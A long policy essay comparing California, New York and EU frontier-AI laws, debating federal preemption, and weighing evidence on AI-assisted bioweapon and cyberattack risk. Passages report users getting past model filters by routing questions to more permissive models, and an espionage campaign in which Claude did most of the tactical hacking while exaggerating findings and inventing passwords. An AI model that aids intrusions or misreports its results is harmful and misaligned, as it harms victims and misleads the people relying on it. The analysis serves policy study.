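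A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists discrimination and privacy only among the matters to consider when looking for other systemic risks.

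| | California | New York | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
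| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The New York fines come from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

### Two test cases

Suppose a large American developer tests a new frontier model and finds that it can give a biology student expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen.

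In California, the company has to explain in its framework how it judges such a capability and how it responds. If it releases the model, it must summarise the assessment and results in its transparency report, though it can redact details to protect public safety. New York will require the same. Under the EU code, the company sends the AI Office a fuller report before it puts the model on the market. Neither state law forbids the release, so a company could in principle disclose the danger, follow its own framework and go ahead.

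Now suppose a user gets past the model's safeguards and starts making the pathogen. If an outbreak kills 60 people, the company has to report it under all three laws. If it kills one person, the EU's definition clearly covers the death, but it's arguable whether California's does. California's law requires the harm to result from a risk of more than 50 casualties, but sets no minimum for the harm itself.

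If the police arrest the user before anyone falls ill, the company probably has nothing to report in either state, because neither the model's help nor a near miss is by itself a critical safety incident. This is an awkward gap in laws about catastrophes, since regulators would rather learn from near misses before an outbreak happens.

The second case is a hypothetical company with 40 employees that sells software for screening résumés. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to reject Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. The company trained it with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply. Civil-rights law still protects applicants, but neither statute helps them find out that they have a claim.

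To cover this case, legislators would have to both lower the thresholds and add discrimination to the definition of catastrophic risk. Lower thresholds alone wouldn't be enough. If OpenAI sold the same screener, its reports could leave out the bias, because losing a job to biased software is not a catastrophic risk under either law. The small company would also remain exempt if only the definition changed, because it would still fall below the thresholds.

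In the EU, the screener is a "high-risk" system with its own disclosure duties, which legislators have postponed until December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models would not apply to the screener.

They might if the company had built its screener on someone else's frontier model, as many small companies now do. The model's developer would have to tell the company about the model's capabilities and limits, and keep a record for the AI Office of any methods it used to detect bias in the training data. If the developer then learned that the model had led to unlawful discrimination, it might have to report this as a serious incident. In California, the developer would only have to publish some basic facts about the model.

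| | Frontier model that helps with a pathogen | Small company's own résumé screener | Screener built on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, public summary of the risk, incident report if people are harmed | Nothing | Model's intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact its developer |
| New York | The same, with a 72-hour deadline | Nothing | The same as in California |
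| EU duties for general-purpose models | Report to the AI Office before release, incident report after serious harm | Nothing | Information for the screening company, records on bias, possibly an incident report |

SB 53 names ten topics for the framework, seven basic facts for the transparency report and four summaries about catastrophic risk, 21 items in all. At most three would be much use to the rejected applicants: the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. Even these would help only applicants who know which model the screener uses, and SB 53 doesn't require the screening company to tell them.

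The disclosures therefore overlap very little in the American laws and moderately in the European one. Europe's broader definitions show that legislators could write a transparency law for frontier models that covers some discrimination, but California and New York chose not to.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found racial bias in a model would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to reconsider the definition of "catastrophic risk".

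A more indirect benefit is that the state learns how to regulate AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. An agency that gets good at this could presumably check claims about bias too, if a later law gave it that job. For now, the evidence covers matters such as models that exploit unknown software flaws or get into outside databases without permission.

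The careers of that report's contributors also show how closely people in this field are connected. Two have since joined Coefficient Giving, one Anthropic, and one the California office that receives the incident reports. Ziosi is now at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which objected when Britain stopped testing for bias.

### What the camps won together

SB 53 came from a mixed coalition. A California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the groups behind the bill. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic power and inequality. Encode began in 2020 as a youth campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, and later also took up catastrophic risk. The Secure AI Project works on the most serious dangers from advanced AI.

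The law contains something for both agendas. Its catastrophic-risk duties bind companies now. The part closest to the concerns of people worried about corporate power is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who can't afford to rent one. Three seats on the 14-member group that designs it go to labour organisations and three to people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

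The camps worked together most successfully in 2025, against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

Civil-rights groups, unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety organisations all opposed the ban, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year ban far too blunt. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses, then abandoned it after campaigners objected that the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

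The ban exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so ordinary discrimination law would have stayed in force. States would have lost laws written specifically for AI, including requirements to audit hiring software or tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure rules were among the most vulnerable, because few general laws make a company explain how its software works.

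Both camps gained from the vote. People concerned with present harms kept existing laws, such as New York City's audit requirement, Colorado's anti-discrimination act (which had not yet taken effect) and dozens of state laws on deepfakes. Safety advocates had hardly any state laws to lose, but they kept the chance to pass some. SB 53 became law three months later, and the RAISE Act followed before the end of the year.

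Concern about present harms probably did more to win the vote than concern about catastrophic risk. Blackburn's public concerns were about children and musicians, and it's hard to imagine 99 senators voting to protect a future requirement to publish biosecurity assessments. This is one of the clearest cases in the dispute of the two agendas complementing each other, though the present-harms side mainly helped the safety side.

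Supporters of a ban tried again that winter but failed to get one into the annual defence bill, whose AI provisions dealt with military and intelligence uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court to block it.

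### Where their interests part

People can agree that states should be free to regulate AI and still want different laws. Berger and Oehlsen often find rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive, but they list SB 53 among the policy proposals that Coefficient Giving considers valuable. They also want regulation to be proportionate to the risk. These views are consistent because SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very rich companies, while a hiring law may apply to thousands of employers, including small ones.

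A critic would answer that the number of employers is the reason to regulate hiring. Biased software could put many thousands of people out of work without any single decision looking like a disaster. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it could never count their combined losses, however large. Likewise, a model that stole $2 billion in one autonomous attack would be a catastrophic risk, but a million separate $2,000 scams probably would not count, even though the total loss would be the same.

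Müller and Spielkamp would start with a different kind of disclosure, the fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how a system affects people's rights in the setting where it is used. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for these assessments. Such an assessment could catch the biased résumé screener, but the employer or the screening company would have to produce it. That would add paperwork for businesses that SB 53 does not cover.

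California's 2025 session gives critics some evidence. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell applicants and workers when automated systems helped make decisions about them. The rejected applicants in the second case lack that notice. Newsom objected that the bill would burden any business that used even innocuous software.

Within about a month, the governor signed a transparency bill on catastrophic risk and vetoed one on a present harm. But he also signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide, and the year before, he had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. A simpler explanation than displacement is that he prefers laws that affect few companies. That preference still favours safety advocates when they ask for rules on only the largest developers.

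Companies have reasons to prefer such rules too. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which includes duties concerning weapons and loss of control. It refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which might help artists whose work it had copied.

### How a federal law could override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Nobody can enforce a preempted state law, even if the state hasn't repealed it.

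Federal preemption of state law is the clearest way that displacement could happen in law. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk that also stopped states from enforcing AI hiring rules, anyone could read the clause, list the rules it blocked and find the people who had lost protection. The claim that talk of catastrophe used up Congress's time involves much more guesswork, because it requires an estimate of what Congress would otherwise have done.

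The scope of the preemption clause matters a great deal. SB 53's own clause overrides city and county rules only if they date from 2025 or later and deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a California city can still regulate hiring software. A federal law with equally narrow wording would cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave present-harm laws alone, while a ban on state laws "regulating artificial intelligence" would cancel nearly all of them.

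AI companies would like one national rule instead of 50, so an override is an obvious thing to offer them in return for accepting federal duties. Suppose a federal frontier law is worth 10 units of good, the state frontier laws it replaces are worth 4 and the present-harm laws it cancels are worth 8. An advocate who considers only catastrophic risk sees a gain of

10 − 4 = 6 units,

but someone who considers both agendas sees a loss of

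10 − 4 − 8 = −2 units.

The advocate could support the deal in good faith and without any hostility to civil rights. Other people would bear the cost.

Congress came closest to such a deal in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the release. The preemption applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also included a provision for workers that would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

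The bipartisan AI regulation bill met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Safety advocates also criticised it, refusing to accept an override of state laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the override, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, according to ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

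In July, Obernolte, Trahan, the Republican Scott Franklin and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September paired a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

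In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics attacked its override of state laws mainly for what it would do to those on catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would have cancelled the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois while explicitly exempting child safety and other laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

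The draft would have replaced those laws with weak federal rules. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department would have needed a court order to block a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

The draft is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophic-risk law would override protections against present harms. However, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the override was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. With imprecise wording, a judge might have to decide whether a state rule on biased hiring also counts as a rule on frontier AI when the hiring software runs on a frontier model.

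### The proposals in Congress now

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December 2026, the three main proposals in Congress had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

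| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Government can block models, but sets no binding safety standards |
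| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, that could help people whom AI agents harm in ways well short of a catastrophe. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

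The sponsors of a proposed federal AI safety law promote the fact that it would leave state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will back federal rules on frontier AI that don't override state laws.

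These proposals would do little directly about present harms. The three bills concentrate on frontier models, so the company with the biased résumé screener would probably not have to disclose any more than it does now. But a state could still require it to disclose more.

None of the three has passed, and an override of state law could return in negotiations. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act, which would have cancelled state frontier laws. He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking. If Republican votes depend on restoring the override, safety advocates will have to decide how much state law they would give up, including laws that protect people from harms the advocates don't work on.

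## How concrete is the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons?

Laws on frontier models are worth bargaining over only if the dangers they cover are real. The safety advocates' third reply is that the misuse of AI for biological weapons, at least, is a concrete danger. Critics answer that it has never happened. The two sides often talk past each other, because people call a risk "concrete" when it passes any of four quite different tests:

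- It has happened, and someone can point to the victims.
- Researchers have measured the capability that would cause the harm.
- People know the causal steps that lead to the harm.
- Responsible bodies, such as governments and companies, accept real costs to prevent it.

A risk can pass some of these tests and fail others. An accidental nuclear war has never happened, so it fails one test, but it easily passes the other three. Early in the AIDS epidemic, people were dying but doctors didn't know the cause. Biased hiring software passes all four, though in the United States it passes the last one less convincingly than it did in 2024.

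Critics usually call AI-assisted bioweapons speculative because there has been no attack, while advocates who consider the risk concrete usually point to measurements or to AI companies being worried enough to act.

### Has it happened?

Biological attacks have happened without AI. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning by contaminating salad bars, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. No publicly known attack has depended on AI, so the critics are right on that point.

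The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported a weapons programme. One user wanted help applying for a grant to do work at a military research institute, and that work could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, which came through a platform that disguised its customers' locations. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned and had the platform send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

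In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. A third user had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that Claude-assisted biological threats are imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

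*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes well beyond what Anthropic claims, and outsiders can't check it because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The cases are decent evidence that well-equipped laboratories want AI's help badly enough to get round the rules, but weak evidence that anyone is using it to build a weapon.

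### The early studies, and who paid

Two studies from January 2024 measured how much chatbots helped beyond the internet alone, and both found little uplift. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams at RAND act as attackers and write plans, some using only the internet and others using a chatbot as well. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

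OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than biologists without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating either study as conclusive. RAND, for example, recruited only 15 groups of three, and both studies judged what people wrote, not what they could do in a laboratory. The models tested are now about three years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

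Eight months after receiving $10 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity, RAND published a study that made the danger look smaller, which counts against critics' suspicion that the funder's grants bought alarm. Berger and Oehlsen compare the study with a paper that found language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. They note that the two papers looked at somewhat different conditions and that both came from groups their organisation has funded, though that doesn't necessarily mean it paid for either study. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views on AI risk.

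This is good evidence that the funder doesn't insist on a conclusion, but it isn't evidence about displacement, because a funder can shift attention just by choosing the question. Researchers who find that chatbots don't help bioterrorists have still spent months studying bioterrorism, and officials have still spent time reading their paper.

### Better than the experts, on paper

By 2025, results on written tests were no longer reassuring. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The virologists who took it had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model scored higher than 94 per cent of them, even on questions in their own specialties. The model, OpenAI's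 o3, got more than half of the questions wrong, but the virologists averaged only about 22 per cent correct.

A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model could guide someone through an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published alongside a new model's results, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses mainly on the gap between such scores and real-world risk in the review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

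Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use AI models to solve biology problems. They gave 57 people eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

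The study was only partly randomised and involved no laboratory work. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and written problems, alternating between working with and without AI.

### The laboratory trial

Researchers at Los Alamos tried a hands-on comparison in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), but about ten participants were too few to show much. The only large randomised trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of them at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

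The study's 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

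| What people achieved | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who came to at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main measure, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. The tasks were much harder than they expected, and AI was much less useful.

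So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks quite likely, but a very large one doesn't. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend.

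Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think the models had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

The participants' work was easier than an attacker's because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so many of them probably got less help from the models than a determined person would. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

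Safety researchers took the result seriously. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who says the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That counts against the complaint that no evidence could make safety researchers less worried.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity group, worked with RAND to analyze the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many people had taken the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill holds beginners back, but the researchers found another cause.

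They looked at one task that began with planning at a computer and ended with work at the bench. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had planned it correctly and only 12 had finished, a success rate at the bench of

12 / 56 = 21%.

But the notebooks showed that just 29 of them had been following a plan that could have worked. The rate among those people was

12 / 29 = 41%.

Much of what looked like clumsiness was bad planning, often based on bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

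The reanalysis presents the 41 per cent as an upper estimate, because people who planned badly might have failed at the bench anyway. Better advice would not necessarily lead to more finished viruses either, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models. Still, the reanalysis makes the 2025 result much less reassuring. People's manual skill in the lab stays much the same, but if AI errors were a large part of the barrier, that barrier gets lower with each generation of models.

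Beginners may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that lone amateurs gain information but still struggle with the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment and turn better information into results. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a small improvement there could matter more. Insiders can bypass controls altogether. The review also warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories, so the contrast between 4.16 and 1.42 is suggestive at most. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, the people in Anthropic's five cases.

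### From an answer to an outbreak

The causal steps are known in outline. Someone has to want to cause an outbreak, plan it, get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. The uncertainty is about how much AI changes each step and how much each step matters.

Take an invented attacker who has a 30 per cent chance of planning correctly, then a 10 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work, then a 1 per cent chance of getting everything else right, including the materials. The chance of success is

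0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

If AI triples the chance of good planning and doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, it becomes

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0018, or 18 in 10,000.

With AI, the danger is six times as great, but the attacker still nearly always fails. Sceptics will stress the failure rate and advocates the increase, which is what matters if there are enough attackers. Halving an attacker's chance of getting materials also halves the overall risk, with or without AI.

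The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift in wet-lab skill. Presumably that's because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and because some human-caused outbreaks would start with an accident.

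The sceptics' best argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Their favourite example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, then turned to nerve gas. If chatbots mainly supply text, and Aum didn't fail for lack of text, then AI doesn't remove the main obstacle. Many biologists find this persuasive. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese-language article from September 2026, notes that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough.

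Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that this diagnostic skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't need it.

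The trial supports both sides a little. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. Yet hardly anyone finished the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues' argument is also awkward for advocates who want to focus on AI, because if amateurs can learn the basic skills from videos, the danger existed before chatbots did, and controls on materials may do more good than controls on models.

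Not every alarming headline about AI and biology is sound. In September 2025 researchers reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had designed new viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that calling them "novel" is a stretch, because the model had trained on so many close relatives of the virus it was asked for. The same writer still wants scientists to stop this research, and the two views are consistent because a capability can be overhyped today and also too dangerous to pursue.

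### What companies and governments do about it

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because of concern about biological and chemical weapons. In June OpenAI said it expected its next models to be able to give novices meaningful help, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research report. In July OpenAI applied its own stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer.

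Anthropic's own small trials had found that Opus 4 notably helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need the new level, but it could no longer rule that out. Its listed measures for models at this level include real-time conversation filters, later monitoring, limits on access, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against model theft.

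Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, so the company acted nine months before the best evidence appeared, and that evidence suggested only a modest danger from beginners. Whether the company overreacted depends on the safeguards' downsides. It is also unclear how well the safeguards worked at first, since nearly 90 per cent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from the same period, said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

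Anthropic designed its 2025 filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. With Claude Fable 5, it began restricting a wide range of biology questions that have both good and bad uses, because it could no longer be sure that the model wouldn't help an expert do harm. It now thinks it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also puts trusted access for defenders first among its five pillars, ahead of faster medical countermeasures and earlier warning of outbreaks.

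This is largely voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required Anthropic to block its five cases, and finds gaps in the rules on screening DNA orders and risky research. Governments have mostly limited themselves to testing models and passing disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, works with OpenAI on measuring biological dangers.

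The risk passes this test, but passing proves less than it seems to in an argument about displacement. If fellows and grantees funded by philanthropists helped persuade officials to worry about bioweapons, the officials' worry doesn't prove that the fellows and grantees were right. Companies may also want people to think their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Their actions are stronger evidence than their warnings, because a company loses revenue when it turns away paying biologists.

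### Why not wait for an attack?

A critic could accept everything above and still say that governments should deal first with harms that already have victims. That rule is sensible for common harms but works badly for rare and severe ones, because we can infer very little about the risk of an attack from the fact that none has happened.

Suppose someone is evenly split between two views. On one, the chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. On the other, it is practically zero. If the first view is right, the chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe is

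0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96.

After four quiet years, the probability that the first view is right is therefore

(0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

Four years without an attack, about the time since ChatGPT came out, should lower this person's confidence in the first view from 50 per cent to 49. Even if that view put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent a year, their confidence would fall only to about 40 per cent. Anyone who insists on clearer evidence of this kind would have to wait until the catastrophe happened.

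This reasoning would protect any imagined disaster from refutation only if an attack were the only possible evidence. Researchers can also measure capabilities, and in biology the results have sometimes undercut the worry. RAND found no effect in 2024, and the results of the 2025 trial were far below the forecasts. Experiments can therefore count against the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons, which sets it apart from fears that can't be tested.

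METR distinguishes between when a company should start building safeguards and when it has to switch them on, and suggests that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to develop. Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A company that waited for a trial to show that filters were needed would start building them when the tested model was already out of date.

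Safeguards can block useful work, such as by refusing to answer a vaccine researcher's question, and advocates sometimes overlook this. Better measurement would help keep safeguards proportionate. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and METR's author wants about two like it every year. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them. Two trials at that price would cost less than 0.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

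## How concrete is the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks?

AI-assisted cyberattacks have had victims, unlike AI-assisted biological weapons so far. They also pass the other three tests of concreteness. Governments have measured what the models can do, security specialists understand how a break-in leads to harm, and companies and agencies accept real burdens to prevent it. But the publicly known cases are thefts and spying, and none has come near a catastrophe.

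### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. In the fullest account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

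Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to attacking it and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work.

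The 80 to 90 per cent covers the attacks themselves and leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people did it. Suppose they spent 400 hours on that software, and then ran a campaign that took 100 hours, of which Claude did 85. Claude's share of the whole job would be

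85 / (400 + 100) = 17%.

If the group used the same software for ten such campaigns, the share would rise to

850 / (400 + 1,000) ≈ 61%.

So the human share shrinks as attackers reuse the software, and shrinks much further if they can get it from someone else. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download software that did much the same job.

Outside experts mostly accepted that the break-ins had happened but argued about how much the AI had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attacker, and said existing security products could already detect the methods. Klein replied that the company had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing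 the campaign but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had speeded up and which ordinary tools could have done.

Easterly's objection is the important one because it is about uplift. Nobody ran the same campaign without Claude, so there is no baseline for measuring it. The closest substitute is Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but that estimate comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

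Academics were divided as well. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like a hybrid, and that existing automation could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated, and was still worried because the tools are so easy to get. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suspected they wanted the US government to notice.

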